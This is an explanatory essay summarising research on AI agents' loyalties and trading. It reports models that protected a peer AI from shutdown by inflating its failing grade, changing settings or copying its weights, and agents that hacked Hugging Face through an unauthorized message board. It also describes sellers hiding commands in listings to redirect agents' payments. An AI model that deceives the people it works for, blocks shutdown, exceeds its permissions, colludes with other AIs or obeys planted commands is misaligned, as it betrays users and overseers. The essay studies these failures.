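Models sometimes protect another AI even when that means disobeying a user. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues gave eight models ordinary office tasks that could lead to another AI being shut down. In one task, a model had to grade 20 answers by another AI, knowing the company would retire that AI if its score was too low. The answers deserved a failing score. In another task, the model had to delete files from a server that held the other AI's weights.

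All eight models sometimes protected the other AI, though nobody had asked them to and they had learned only how well it had worked with them in the past. For example, they inflated its grade, changed the settings so that it could not be shut down, or copied its weights to another server. They did this even for an AI that had been uncooperative, but more often for one that had been helpful, with rates as high as 99 per cent.

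*Peer Preservation in LLMs* describes an attempt to replicate these results with five of the models and at least 50 runs per condition. The general pattern reappeared in most scenarios, but the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points.

The replication also tested whether the models were loyal specifically to AIs. For four models, the researchers replaced the other AI with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. The models protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. This is fairly strong evidence against a special loyalty to other AIs, though the researchers tested only one way of telling the models about their colleague.

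The deciding factor seemed to be that the other party was a colleague. The company that wanted an honest grade was misled in both cases. This fits Assadi's view that future divisions might be between mixed alliances of humans and AIs rather than between humans and AIs. It is not reassuring for users, however, because an AI agent that shields its colleagues may be a poor judge of complaints against them.

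The AI agents in these experiments had no real relationship to protect, because the researchers had written the history of cooperation and the other AI could not return the favour. A real incident offers some evidence of AI agents acting together against an outsider. According to *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, AI agents inside OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had set up a message board without permission and took unauthorized actions to help one another.

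### Buying and selling for people

An AI agent can also let a human down by trading badly, even if it is loyal. Microsoft researchers studied this in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), using a simulated market where customers' AI agents searched for businesses, exchanged messages with the businesses' AI agents, and paid for what the customers wanted. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors.

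The researchers measured how much customers gained. If the dishes a customer wanted usually cost $20, the researchers valued getting all of them, with the right amenities, at $40. A customer whose AI agent found a suitable restaurant charging $18 gained $22. If the AI agent paid $18 to a restaurant that lacked something the customer had asked for, the customer lost $18.

When the researchers gave the AI agents three suitable businesses to choose from, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result, but they did less well when they had to search for themselves. Customers' total gain also fell when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, by about 4 per cent with GPT-4o and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

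Dishonest sellers could exploit some AI agents. Bansal and colleagues let businesses invent awards and customer reviews, warn falsely about their rivals, or hide commands to the customer's AI agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two smaller models were much easier to fool, and hidden commands often led them to send every payment to the dishonest business.

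A dishonest business also faced no later punishment, because the AI agents did not learn from earlier deals and could not warn one another. The market lacked even bilateral reputation. When Zhu and colleagues added gossip to a simpler market game, the AI agents earned more overall. Both markets consisted entirely of AI agents, so neither experiment showed whether the agents would listen to a complaint from a human trader.

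The largest bias in Microsoft's market was towards the first offer received. Every model tested chose it 60 to 100 per cent of the time, and the models often ignored the third offer completely. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, which could make speed more valuable than quality or price. Unless he used an AI agent to reply, a human shopkeeper would seldom be first and could lose most of his customers to faster rivals, even if the customers' AI agents had no bias against humans.
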